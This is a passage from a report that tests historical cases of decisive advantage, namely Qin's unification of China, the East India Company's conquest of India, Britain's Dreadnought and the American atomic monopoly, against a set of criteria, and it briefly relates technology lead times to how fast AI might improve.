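Qin lay at the western edge of the Chinese states, and between 419 and 385 BCE it lost a large area beside the Yellow River to its neighbour Wei. In 356 BCE its ruler let Shang Yang, an adviser from the east, begin a series of reforms. The political scientist Victoria Hui points out in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) that most of the ideas came from earlier reformers, particularly in Wei. Qin applied them more thoroughly than anyone else had.

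Shang Yang's officials registered every household, gave land to all registered men and taxed them directly. By one estimate the state took nearly two-thirds of what a household produced, although Hui notes that nobody has studied the whole burden systematically. The same men had to serve in the army. Soldiers earned rank, land and servants for success, which usually meant bringing back enemy heads, and faced torture or death for deserting. Officials chosen for ability replaced the nobles who had inherited their hold on government, in a hierarchy that ran from the court down to the village. Neighbours had to report one another's crimes.

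This system let Qin raise large armies from its own population, without hiring foreigners or bargaining with powerful nobles. Qin's next ruler had Shang Yang killed in 338 BCE but kept the reforms.

Hui counted the wars that involved at least one great power. Qin started 11 of the 161 such wars between 656 and 357 BCE (7%) and 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221 BCE (54%). It won 47 of those 51.

An army usually gets weaker the further it goes from home, so Qin took nearby land first and used it as a base for the next campaign. Some of its most useful gains lay outside the main contest. In 316 BCE it conquered the Sichuan basin, to the south, and irrigation later made the plain there a major source of grain. About 70 years after that, the state of Han reportedly sent an engineer to persuade Qin to dig a huge canal, hoping the work would exhaust it. Qin discovered the plot but let him finish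 the canal, and gained a large area of good farmland.

### Splitting the alliances

The obvious remedy for the weaker states was to ally against Qin, a policy called *hezong*. Qin's opposing policy, *lianheng*, was to draw them into separate deals. A conqueror needs a much smaller advantage if it fights its rivals one at a time, as Lanchester's equations showed, so Qin's chances depended heavily on which policy won.

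Hui found only eight allied responses to Qin's 51 wars. Qin beat or broke up five of these alliances, and the three that defeated it did no lasting damage. The other six states attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars.

Part of the trouble was that for several decades Qin did not look like the main threat. Qi, on the east coast, was at least as strong until 284 BCE, when an alliance encouraged by Qin crushed it. By then Han and Wei had lost their best troops, and five years later Qin took the western half of Chu's territory.

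Qin's diplomats also lied and paid bribes. In 312 BCE they promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of land (one *li* is about half a kilometre) if he would abandon his alliance with Qi. When he did, Qin handed over only six *li*. The furious king attacked twice without proper planning and lost both times, and Qi did not intervene.

Zhao was the last state whose army could face Qin alone. In 262 BCE the two began fighting over a district that had belonged to Han. Zhao's general, Lian Po, stayed behind his fortifications at Changping, and after two years Qin had not beaten him. Qin then bribed officials at the Zhao court to have Lian Po dismissed. His successor attacked, and the Qin army surrounded his troops and cut off their food. The survivors surrendered after 46 days, in 260 BCE, and Qin killed nearly all of them. The traditional figure of 400,000 dead is probably much too high, but archaeologists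 have found mass graves at the site. Hui thinks such massacres were deliberate policy, because a state that had lost its soldiers as well as its land could not recover quickly.

Hui estimates that by 257 BCE Qin held about half of the territory in the system, and that the other six states could no longer match it even together. That date may be a little early, because in 247 BCE an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance collapsed. Hui mentions this episode as a reason not to rely too much on arithmetic.

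From 236 BCE Qin stopped taking its neighbours' land piece by piece and set out to destroy them. Li Si, an adviser to King Zheng, had warned that delay would give the other states time to recover and unite. Qin conquered Han in 230 BCE, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. Han and Wei had already shrunk to the size of a single prefecture each. Since all six states had their own tax collectors and local officials, Qin could turn them into prefectures and counties fairly easily.

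Zheng took the title of First Emperor and kept expanding north into the steppe and south towards what is now Vietnam. These frontiers were poor and far away, so conquest stopped paying for itself just as he was demanding more taxes, soldiers and forced labour. Revolts broke out in 209 BCE, the year after he died, and the dynasty had collapsed by 206 BCE. Liu Bang, a minor official who had joined the rebels, won the civil war that followed. In 202 BCE he founded the Han dynasty, which kept much of Qin's administration and lasted, with one interruption, until AD 220.

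### Why no European state did the same

Hui compares ancient China with Europe between 1495 and 1815, where no state managed to conquer the rest. The usual explanations are the theorist Kenneth Waltz's, that other states balance against a leader, and Robert Gilpin's, that each further conquest takes more resources and yields less. Hui accepts that both things happen, and in China they had stopped five other states, over more than three centuries, before Qin began its rise.

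In her view, European rulers failed largely because of how they paid for war. The kings of France and their Habsburg rivals hired mercenaries, took out loans they could not sustain and sold government offices. These methods raised armies quickly but left the state with less income and control afterwards. Neither side could defeat the other completely, and many wars ended with the borders close to where they had started.

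Revolutionary France brought in conscription, direct administration and promotion by merit, much as Qin had done, and by 1810 Napoleon was close to dominating the continent. But allies supplied about half of the 600,000 men he raised to attack Russia in 1812. Qin had reportedly raised an army of the same size for its invasion of Chu entirely from its own subjects, even though France's population of about 25 million was probably larger than that of all the warring Chinese states combined. Napoleon's allies could change sides, and Britain, which could borrow from its own public, used its money to lure them away. He also couldn't massacre defeated armies that he might need the following year, so Prussia and Austria could rebuild theirs.

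This is more persuasive about finance than about geography. Hui replies to geographical explanations that mountains and great rivers divided the Chinese states too. But armies can cross rivers, and none of Qin's enemies was protected by anything like the English Channel and the world's strongest navy. Comparing two systems also can't tell us how much each difference contributed, and Napoleon might well have failed even with Qin's tax registers.

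### The East India Company takes Bengal

Indian rulers could capture the East India Company's forts, but they could not cross the sea to reach London. For its first century and a half, the Company mainly traded from a few fortified ports under the Mughal emperors. The emperors lost control of their provinces after 1707, and by the 1750s the nawab, or governor, of Bengal was independent in practice.

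At Plassey in June 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 Company troops against some 50,000 under the nawab, Siraj ud-Daula. About two-thirds of Clive's men were sepoys, Indian soldiers with European training. Clive had already conspired with Bengal's richest bankers and with one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept a large part of the army out of the battle, so the difference in numbers mattered little. About 20 Company soldiers died. Mir Jafar became nawab and owed the Company and its officers a fortune.

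The Battle of Buxar, in October 1764, was a better test of strength. About 7,000 Company troops fought an allied force of perhaps 40,000 men under the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh, and Mir Qasim, a later nawab whom the Company had installed and then driven out. The Company won, with more than 800 of its troops killed or wounded.

In 1765 the emperor granted the East India Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, where at least 20 million people lived. Clive sent the directors in London this forecast.

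| Item | Million rupees a year |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 25.0 |
| Civil and military costs | −6.0 |
| Allowance for the nawab | −4.2 |
| Payment to the emperor | −2.6 |
| Left for the Company | 12.2 (about £1.65 million) |

The real surplus was much less dependable. Military costs rose, Company officials enriched themselves, and a famine in 1769–70 killed millions. In 1773 the Company needed a loan of £1.4 million from the British government, which demanded more say in the Company's affairs. Still, the Company now had the taxes of one of the richest provinces in India, and no other European company there had anything comparable.

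### Mysore and the Marathas

The Company's strongest opponents after 1765 were Mysore, in the south, and the Marathas, a confederacy of ruling families who held much of western and central India. At first the Company did badly against both. Haidar Ali of Mysore dictated peace outside Madras in 1769. The Marathas forced a Company army to accept terms at Wadgaon in 1779, and Mysore destroyed a Company force of nearly 4,000 men at Pollilur in 1780.

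That year the Marathas, Mysore and Hyderabad, the other large southern state, agreed to fight the Company together. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor-general, dealt with the allies separately, much as Qin might have done. He returned a district to Hyderabad, paid the Maratha ruler of Nagpur to keep his army out of Bengal, and made peace with the remaining Marathas in 1782, which left Mysore fighting alone. Bengal's taxes helped pay for the defence of Madras and Bombay, which could not support themselves.

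By 1790 the Marathas and Hyderabad were fighting on the Company's side against Haidar's son, Tipu Sultan. In 1792 Tipu had to give up half his territory and pay 33 million rupees. Troops from the Company and Hyderabad stormed his capital in 1799 and killed him.

The Marathas failed to unite against the Company. In 1803 two of their leading families, Scindia and Bhonsle, went to war with it while a third, Holkar, stood aside. At Assaye that September, Arthur Wellesley, the future Duke of Wellington, led fewer than 10,000 men against at least 40,000 with about 100 guns. He won, but with nearly 1,600 casualties. Holkar fought the Company alone the following year. The Company fielded more than 100,000 men for the last Maratha war, in 1817–18, which ended the confederacy.

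The Company's army grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to more than 150,000 in 1805, most of them Indian. Its revenue in India rose from about £8 million a year in the late 1790s to about £15 million in 1805–06.

The Company achieved some of this growth without battles. In a subsidiary alliance, an Indian ruler gave up his independent foreign policy and paid for Company troops to protect him. If he fell behind on the payments, the Company took land instead. Awadh lost about half of its territory this way in 1801. Its ruler found it hard to refuse because the Company controlled the army he was paying for.

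### Money and credit

The Company's weapons were not much better than its opponents'. By the 1790s the larger Indian armies had flintlock muskets and good artillery. Mysore's iron-cased rockets outperformed European ones, and the British later based their own rockets on them. Scindia employed European officers to train his infantry, and his foundries made cannon that the British captured and thought good enough to reuse.

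Historians such as Tirthankar Roy and Randolf Cooper therefore put more weight on money. Roy emphasises that many Indian rulers depended on local lords and military contractors, who kept much of the revenue. The Company gradually took over tax collection and spent the proceeds on a standing army under its own command. This is close to Hui's account of Qin, and the rulers who relied on contractors had some of the same problems as the French and Habsburg kings she describes.

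Cooper, who studied the war of 1803, also stresses the competition for military labour. Experienced soldiers in India could choose their employer, and the Company usually paid on time, while some of its rivals' troops waited months for their wages. Just before the war, the Company offered pay to British officers who would leave Scindia's service, and many accepted.

The Company could borrow in London and in India. Indian bankers lent it money because its Bengal revenue made repayment likely, and they could move funds to its armies with bills of exchange. Credit let it fight before the taxes came in, and each victory gave it more tax revenue to borrow against.

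But borrowing makes it hard to tell whether conquest paid for itself. Arthur Wellesley's brother Richard, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, conquered so much so quickly that the Company's debt reached around £30 million, and the alarmed directors recalled him. Finance also doesn't explain how 7,000 men beat 40,000 at Buxar. Drill and discipline must have mattered a good deal there, although regular pay helped keep trained regiments together.

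### The Crown takes over

The Company conquered the Sikh kingdom of Punjab, the last large independent state in India, in 1849. By then the Company had long been under the British government's control. Parliament put its political decisions under a government board in 1784, ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813, and in 1833 told it to stop trading altogether. After that, it was a private company that governed India on the British state's behalf.

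In 1857 most of the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and much of northern India rebelled. British troops and loyal Indian regiments crushed the rebellion. No Indian ruler had been able to remove the Company, but in 1858 Parliament did so with a single act that transferred its territories and army to the Crown.

### The ruler and the empire

The 25-year test gives different answers for the actor that won and for the unified rule it created, so the table treats them separately.

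| Test | Qin | East India Company |
|---|---|---|
| One actor | Passes | Passes at first; doubtful after 1784 |
| Real boundary | Passes for the seven states, which existed before the contest | Passes: sea and mountains, with a gap in the north-west |
| Superior to all rivals combined | Fails for most of the contest; probably passes by 236 BCE | Fails in 1780; probably passes from 1818 |
| The actor lasts 25 years | Fails: 15 years | Passes: 40 years from 1818 |
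| Unified rule lasts 25 years | Passes: the Han dynasty restored it after four years of civil war | Passes: until 1947, under the Crown |

Qin therefore isn't a full case of a local decisive advantage, although it is the most complete conquest in this report so far. Its rulers dominated the system for about half a century if we count from 257 BCE, but they controlled all of it for only 15 years before a rebel took over their empire. How long the Company's control lasted depends on the starting date. It controlled Bengal for 93 years, but if control of India has to include Punjab, it controlled India for nine.

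Neither Qin nor the East India Company was stronger than its combined rivals until it had absorbed or crippled several of them. Qin in 356 BCE and the Company in 1765 had a better way of using land to raise soldiers than their rivals did. Qin took more than a century to turn this advantage into superiority, and the Company took about fifty years. Both had time because their rivals, who could have copied much of what they were doing, were slow to reform or already too weak.

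### How often one state dominates

Two conquests can't tell us whether this outcome is common. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested Waltz's claim that a leading state provokes enough resistance to restore a balance. The theory grew out of European history, so they looked for evidence elsewhere. Their eight case studies cover

- Assyria and the Middle East, 900–600 BCE
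- Persia and the Greek city-states in the fifth century BCE
- the Greek states and the rise of Rome around 200 BCE
- India, about 600–232 BCE
- China before Qin's unification
- the Roman constitution and Roman expansion
- the Americas, 1400–1800
- East Asia, 1300–1900.

The journal article *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) also presents the book's results. Hui wrote the chapter on China, so the book does not independently support her account of Qin.

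Kaufman and colleagues treat states as a single system if each has to take the others' behaviour into account. They call a system hierarchical once one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. Resistance counts as balancing only if it aims to check the state that might dominate the whole system. Allying with that state against a local enemy therefore counts as helping that state, even if the alliance seems sensible at the time. By these standards, the case studies ended in domination "over and over again".

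They blame failures to resist on uncertainty about who the main threat is, as well as the usual reluctance to take on the burden of resistance. They also say that newcomers from the edge of the modern European system, such as Russia and the United States, repeatedly helped restore the balance of power. India fits this idea poorly, because the newcomer there, the East India Company, became the conqueror.

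The book's concluding chapter counts the decades that a much larger set of systems spent with one, two or several leading powers. According to Oxford University Press's *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?*, the survey covers more than forty systems and 7,500 years, and balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common. The 7,500 years presumably add together systems that existed at the same time, since the first states are little more than 5,000 years old. Europe was exceptional in never having had a single dominant power.

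David Wilkinson, another political scientist, has spent years coding individual systems in the same units. His paper *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC* defines a system as a network of states that have cities and make war and alliances with one another. He assigns the system one of seven structures at ten-year intervals in its history: no great powers, more than three, three, two, one that other states resist or ignore, one that they follow, or a single empire.

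The 2004 study covers 800 years of Middle Eastern history after the Egyptian and Mesopotamian systems merged. Egypt, Assyria and the Hittites each seemed close to taking over the whole system, but none did. For most of the period there were either several great powers or one superpower without an empire, and the structure changed less often over time. The European balance-of-power model predicted this sequence of structures fairly well, but not how states behaved. Wilkinson has also coded India from 550 BC to AD 1800, East Asia from 1025 BC to AD 1850, and the Egyptian and Mesopotamian systems separately before they merged.

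Such coding takes a lot of judgement, because boastful kings left many of the best records and scholars disagree about the dates of their reigns. Wilkinson tends to assume that a state missing from the record briefly was occupied with domestic affairs, and that one missing for centuries had collapsed.

The even split between balance and domination is also weaker evidence about local decisive advantages than it might seem. A decade with one leading power can count as unbalanced even if that power's rivals could have defeated it together. Counting decades also gives great weight to a few long-lived empires. An empire that lasts 400 years adds 40 unbalanced decades, while ten rulers who each try to dominate and fail within ten years add only ten balanced ones. Half of all decades could therefore be unbalanced even if nearly every attempt failed.

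Kaufman and colleagues class the Roman system as hierarchical, even though Rome had a powerful neighbour in Parthia, because Rome dominated most of the system. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a system whose boundaries roughly follow the winner's conquests would fail the boundary test.

Defenders of balance-of-power theory could object that the book defines balancing too narrowly. Nexon (2009), who reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, was willing to accept a broader definition, but he thought that even then, at most a weak version of the theory might survive the evidence against it.

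Domination is not necessarily permanent. Rival states divided China for most of the period between AD 220 and 589, and again after 907, so Oxford University Press is wrong to describe China as a case in which empire never broke up again after 221 BCE.

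## Leads among equals: the battleship and the atomic bomb

Qin's rivals could see its reforms working for over a century and mostly failed to copy them. Industrial powers have copied new weapons much faster. When one makes a breakthrough, the others can often build the same thing within a few years of learning it exists, so the leader has little time to turn its lead into a lasting advantage. Rivals raced to match the British battleship *Dreadnought*, completed in 1906, and the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 to 1949.

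### HMS Dreadnought

A typical battleship of 1905 carried four 12-inch guns and many smaller ones of several sizes. Gunners corrected their aim by watching where shells splashed, but at long range they struggled to tell the splashes of different guns apart. Torpedoes were making it dangerous to come close, so the heaviest guns mattered increasingly. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, therefore backed a ship with ten 12-inch guns and otherwise only light weapons. It could fire eight of the ten to one side, twice as many as its predecessors. Steam turbines also made it about three knots faster, so its captain could choose the fighting distance.

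Britain began building HMS Dreadnought in October 1905, and the ship entered service in December 1906. It made all existing battleships obsolete, and Britain had more of them than any other country. Critics complained that Admiral Fisher had thrown away a large lead and let Germany start again almost level. Fisher expected another country to build such a ship soon, and he was probably right. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti had proposed one in print in 1903. In 1905 the US Congress approved two ships with eight heavy guns each, and Japan started a similar ship but finished it with guns of mixed sizes.

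Germany began *Nassau*, the first of four ships, in July 1907 and had it in service by October 1909, 34 months after *Dreadnought* entered service. In 1908 the German parliament approved four large warships a year for the next four years. The new ships were too big for the canal between Germany's Baltic and North Sea ports, and widening it took until 1914.

For about the first two years, Britain had only one of the new battleships, *Dreadnought*, which could not have beaten the whole German fleet. When Germany's first, *Nassau*, entered service, Britain had four, plus three battlecruisers, which had similar guns but thinner armour and more speed. By August 1914 Britain had about 29 ships of the two types and Germany about 18. That lead was enough to keep the German fleet in port for most of the First World War, but it came more from Britain's money and shipyards than from having built the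 first such ship. *Dreadnought* itself never fought another battleship, and its one notable success was ramming a submarine in 1915.

### The American arsenal

The atomic bomb was a much bigger advance. After the war, American analysts estimated that doing the same damage to Hiroshima with ordinary bombs would have taken about 220 B-29 bombers instead of one. But for several years the United States had very few atomic bombs.

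The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official U.S. totals. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher totals, perhaps partly because the two series count at different times of year. The Soviet figures come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

| Year | American weapons (official) | American weapons (Gartner) | Soviet weapons |
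|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

Even the official stockpile figures may overstate how many bombs were ready to use. Early in 1947 the United States probably had the parts for seven bombs but no complete bomb. A team of 39 men needed about two days to assemble one.

Few Americans knew any of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the Atomic Energy Act, complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, 50 or 500. The secrecy may have hidden American weakness less well from Moscow, whose spies had sent it figures on wartime production.

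The bombs also needed aircraft. At first only a modified B-29 could carry them, and it had room for one bomb (Norris, 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). Mechanics spent 6,000 hours turning the first aircraft's two bomb bays into one, and there were 65 of these bombers in total, according to Air & Space's *How B-29 Crews Trained to Drop the Bomb*. By 1947 Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for atomic attack, had half its intended manpower and only 22 suitable B-29s, according to Jacob Battle. The command had no bombs, because a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept them. By January 1949 it had more than 120 suitable aircraft and six teams to assemble bombs, according to Weapons and Warfare.

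These aircraft could not reach most Soviet targets from the United States and return. The first post-war plan for fighting the Soviet Union, called Pincher, relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and India. Crews were also poorly trained. In January 1949 the command's new head, Curtis LeMay, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, and he later said that not one aircraft had completed the mission as planned.

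### What an atomic offensive would have done

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what a planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. The plan was to attack 70 urban areas with 133 bombs in about 30 days. A committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon replied in May 1949. Harmon, Rice and colleagues assumed in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* that every bomb would reach its target, because whether the bombers could get through was outside their remit.

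They estimated that Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40% of its capacity, though not permanently. The attack would cause up to 2.7 million deaths and another four million casualties. Damage to oil refineries would quickly leave the Soviet armed forces short of fuel, and their ability to fight would gradually decline. But the attack would not make the Soviet government surrender or loosen its hold on the country, and it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East.

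Harmon and his colleagues nevertheless wanted to use the bomb early in any war. Nothing else could do such serious damage so fast, and it would save many Allied lives in the fighting that followed.

The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed but thought the losses would be harder to repair than the committee's percentages suggested, because they would come so quickly and fall on vital industries. They regarded the predictions about morale as informed opinion. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949* (Condit 1996) describes their argument over whether the bombers could reach their targets. General Hoyt Vandenberg of the Air Force was confident they could, since Soviet radar and night fighters were poor. Admiral Louis Denfeld of the Navy replied that the Air Force knew too little about Soviet defences to be sure. The two services were competing for the same budget, so neither was a neutral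 judge, but in March 1949 the Joint Intelligence Committee largely sided with Denfeld.

Condit says that budget cuts left the United States with a strategy for general war that accepted the initial loss of Western Europe and East Asia, which is hard to reconcile with the country having a decisive advantage.

The Soviet Union had also just survived a worse attack. The German invasion killed about 27 million Soviet people, ten times the committee's highest estimate, and overran land where about 40% of the population had lived. Lumifer, a commenter in Grace's reading group, made a similar argument and added that losing a few cities might have prompted Stalin to take the rest of Europe. The comparison is inexact because the German invasion took years, during which Soviet factories moved east and American aid arrived. An atomic offensive would have done its damage in a month, and the Soviet Union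 would have had no American aid.

### The case for striking first

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union while it had few or no atomic bombs. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that military planners of the time thought mainly about winning a war and much less about deterring one. Since no defence could stop every bomber, destroying the enemy's bombers before they took off seemed the best protection.

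The idea of striking first reached the White House. In 1946 the United States tested two atomic bombs on ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The board that evaluated the tests recommended changing the traditional American idea of aggression so that the armed forces could strike an enemy preparing an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs marked the relevant paragraphs for President Harry Truman to consider. He did not adopt the proposal, and wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

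The loudest public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the American monopoly had ended and the Korean War had begun. That August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. According to *What Are We Waiting For*, he compared this with the American Revolution, whose leaders had also started a war for a good cause. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told an interviewer that he would attack Soviet atomic sites if ordered to. The Air Force removed him from his post, and Time's *Background For War* credits Truman with muffling official discussion of preventive war. The mathematician John von Neumann also reportedly favoured an immediate attack.

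While only the United States had atomic weapons, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of them. He seems to have hoped that the threat would be enough.

Truman's government rejected preventive war for practical as well as moral reasons. NSC-68, a secret strategy paper from April 1950, called a surprise attack repugnant to many Americans. It also predicted that an attack would not make the Soviet government surrender and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. America's allies would have suffered most from a Soviet counterattack.

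The US government had not decided whether it would use atomic bombs if the Soviet Union started a war. A staff study in FRUS (1952), a State Department collection of documents, cites a September 1948 paper that found no advantage in deciding beforehand.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. In March 1946 advisers including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international authority to own uranium mines and run all dangerous atomic plants. They did not trust inspections alone, since a country could use the same plants to make fuel or bombs.

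Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed as his representative, presented a version of this proposal to the United Nations that June. He added a provision that no country could veto punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, then discuss controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

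Soviet leaders had reasonable grounds for refusing. The United States and its friends had most of the votes in the UN, and the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own bomb programme and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. Even if the Americans later destroyed theirs, they would still know how to make more.

An authority of this kind would have solved one of the world's largest coordination problems, and with its own means of enforcement it might have grown into something like Bostrom's singleton. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that an enforceable treaty could give its leading countries a decisive advantage without a war. The Baruch Plan might have done this for the United States, but Stalin refused it, which suggests that the American lead was not enough to force him to accept.

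### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the explosion a few days later. That summer, American intelligence analysts had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet test.

The Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American one dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of it in June 1945. Soviet scientists could check his description against material from other spies. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief in charge of the programme, insisted on copying a design that was known to work, although his scientists had ideas for a better one.

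Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one or two years. The Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors, and the shortage of uranium caused one of the worst delays. Their scientists also learned a good deal from the official American history of the project, published in August 1945, and from the fact that the bomb had worked. In 1951 they tested a design of their own that was lighter and almost twice as powerful as their first bomb.

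If the Soviet Union had not tested a bomb until 1951, two years later than it did, the United States would have had a much larger arsenal while it still had a monopoly. The official American stockpile grew from 170 weapons in 1949 to 438 in 1951.

### Did the United States have a decisive advantage?

People who think the bomb gave the United States a decisive advantage can point to its effect on Japan, the weakness of Soviet air defences and an American economy that produced nearly half of the world's manufactured goods. Joshua Fox argued in Grace's reading group that the United States might have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities early and replaced its bombs quickly. On this view, the country had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it. Truman's words support the claim that it chose not to attack, but they don't show that an attack would have worked.

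The small size of the American arsenal is the main evidence against a decisive strategic advantage. In 1947 the United States had 13 bombs and 22 suitable bombers, too few to carry out even the plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities, and the Harmon committee did not expect that plan to win the war. Norris argues more generally that the United States could never sustain or exploit its nuclear superiority, since the Soviet Union eventually matched each advance.

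During the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 he blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin. These actions don't show whether he thought the bomb too weak to defeat him or was confident that Truman wouldn't use it.

The small arsenal was partly a choice, which complicates the argument against an American advantage. In July 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected to be making seven bombs a month by December. At that rate the United States would have made 168 in 1946 and 1947, about as many as it had in 1949. But scientists left the project after the war, and in 1946 it shut down one of its three plutonium reactors to keep it from wearing out. A government determined to rule the world would presumably have tried harder, although Groves's forecast may have been too optimistic.

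If the United States had attacked in early 1948 with 168 bombs, the Harmon committee's estimates suggest that the Soviet Union would have kept fighting and invaded Western Europe. But those estimates cover only the first month. The United States could have kept making bombs while the Soviet Union ran out of fuel, and might well have won a long war and stopped the Soviets from building a bomb. It would then have had to occupy the largest country in the world with an army and navy that had shrunk from 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million. Another commenter in Grace's group thought that keeping world domination would have been very hard. The American advantage was probably large enough to decide a war, with terrible death and destruction, but not to give the United States control of the world.

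The United States' military advantage may have been greatest after its atomic monopoly ended. CNDP counts 1,005 American nuclear weapons in 1952 and 50 Soviet ones. A naval officer who attended a Strategic Air Command briefing in 1954 wrote that its plan would leave Russia "a smoking, radiating ruin" within two hours. Pimpale extends the period of American advantage to the mid-1950s for this reason. He also quotes President Eisenhower's objection to such a war, that there were not enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets. By then Soviet bombs could also destroy cities in Western Europe, so the United States could have lost its main allies even if its attack succeeded.

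### How long the next country takes

Bostrom's table of technology races puts the atomic bomb beside five other technologies. These are his dates for the two superpowers.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 |
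| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 |

He infers that the leader in a technology race is typically a few months to a few years ahead. He thinks whether such a lead would be decisive in AI depends on how fast AI improves. If the transition beyond human ability takes longer than weeks but much less than decades, the lead might or might not be decisive. If progress speeds up during the transition, even a follower that has already started could be far behind when the leader finishes.

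The table is better evidence about first demonstrations than about power. The Soviet Union had its first bomb four years after the United States but did not match its number of nuclear weapons until the late 1970s. But the American lead in numbers mattered less and less, because even a few Soviet bombs that survived an attack could destroy American cities. The six technologies also come from one unusually intense rivalry, in which both sides spent heavily to catch up. Other countries took much longer. China, for instance, did not launch a person into space until 2003.

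The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains some of these differences in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In his account, how a new weapon or method spreads depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Rich, established powers can quickly copy something that is expensive but fits their existing organisation. When adoption takes a lot of reorganisation, the inventor may lose its lead to a more flexible rival. Britain built the first true aircraft carrier in 1918, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were using carriers much more effectively.

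Brazil's experience with dreadnoughts shows why the cost of buying a ship should be considered separately from the ability to run it. In January 1910, three months after *Nassau* entered service, a British shipyard delivered the *Minas Geraes*, then one of the most powerful battleships in the world, to the Brazilian navy. Brazil could afford a ship to match those of the great powers, but that November the crew mutinied against flogging, and the navy later struggled to maintain the ship.

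Horowitz thinks nuclear weapons require a great deal of money but comparatively little reorganisation. This is fair for a first bomb, which an ordinary bomber crew could learn to drop. But LeMay's exercise at Dayton suggests that building a force able to fight an atomic war took much more organising.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become much harder to copy. They compare Germany's quick response to *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter. German shipbuilders could adapt skills and machinery they already had. A modern fighter has so many interdependent parts that a small mistake in one can cause failures elsewhere, and much of the knowledge needed to prevent this is unwritten and held by experienced teams. The software grew from about 1,000 lines of code in a 1958 American fighter to 1.7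 million in the F-22. Stolen plans therefore help less than they did in Fuchs's day.

The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, a gap four times as long as the one between *Dreadnought* and *Nassau*. According to the Gillis, the J-20 was still inferior. That supports their argument, but two cases can't establish a trend. China may also be catching up, since two new Chinese stealth aircraft were seen flying in December 2024. The longer lead did not give the United States control over China either. The United States built fewer than 200 F-22s, partly because they were expensive, and China had nuclear weapons throughout.

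### The four tests

The domain in the American case is the whole world, so the lead would have been a full decisive strategic advantage, not just a local one, if it had passed all four tests. In the British case, the domain is naval power.

| Test | Britain with *Dreadnought* | The United States, 1945–49 |
|---|---|---|
| One actor | Passes | Passes |
| Real boundary | Passes: the sea | Passes: the whole world |
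| Superior to all rivals combined | Fails | Probably fails: could not stop a Soviet advance in Europe |
| Lasts 25 years | Fails: 34 months | Fails: 49 months |

Britain had been the leading naval power for a century before *Dreadnought*. Its official aim from 1889 was a fleet as strong as the next two combined, and it did not claim to be stronger than all the others together. By 1909 it was struggling to afford that fleet, and in 1922 it agreed by treaty to let the United States have as many battleships as Britain.

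## Firms that controlled a market

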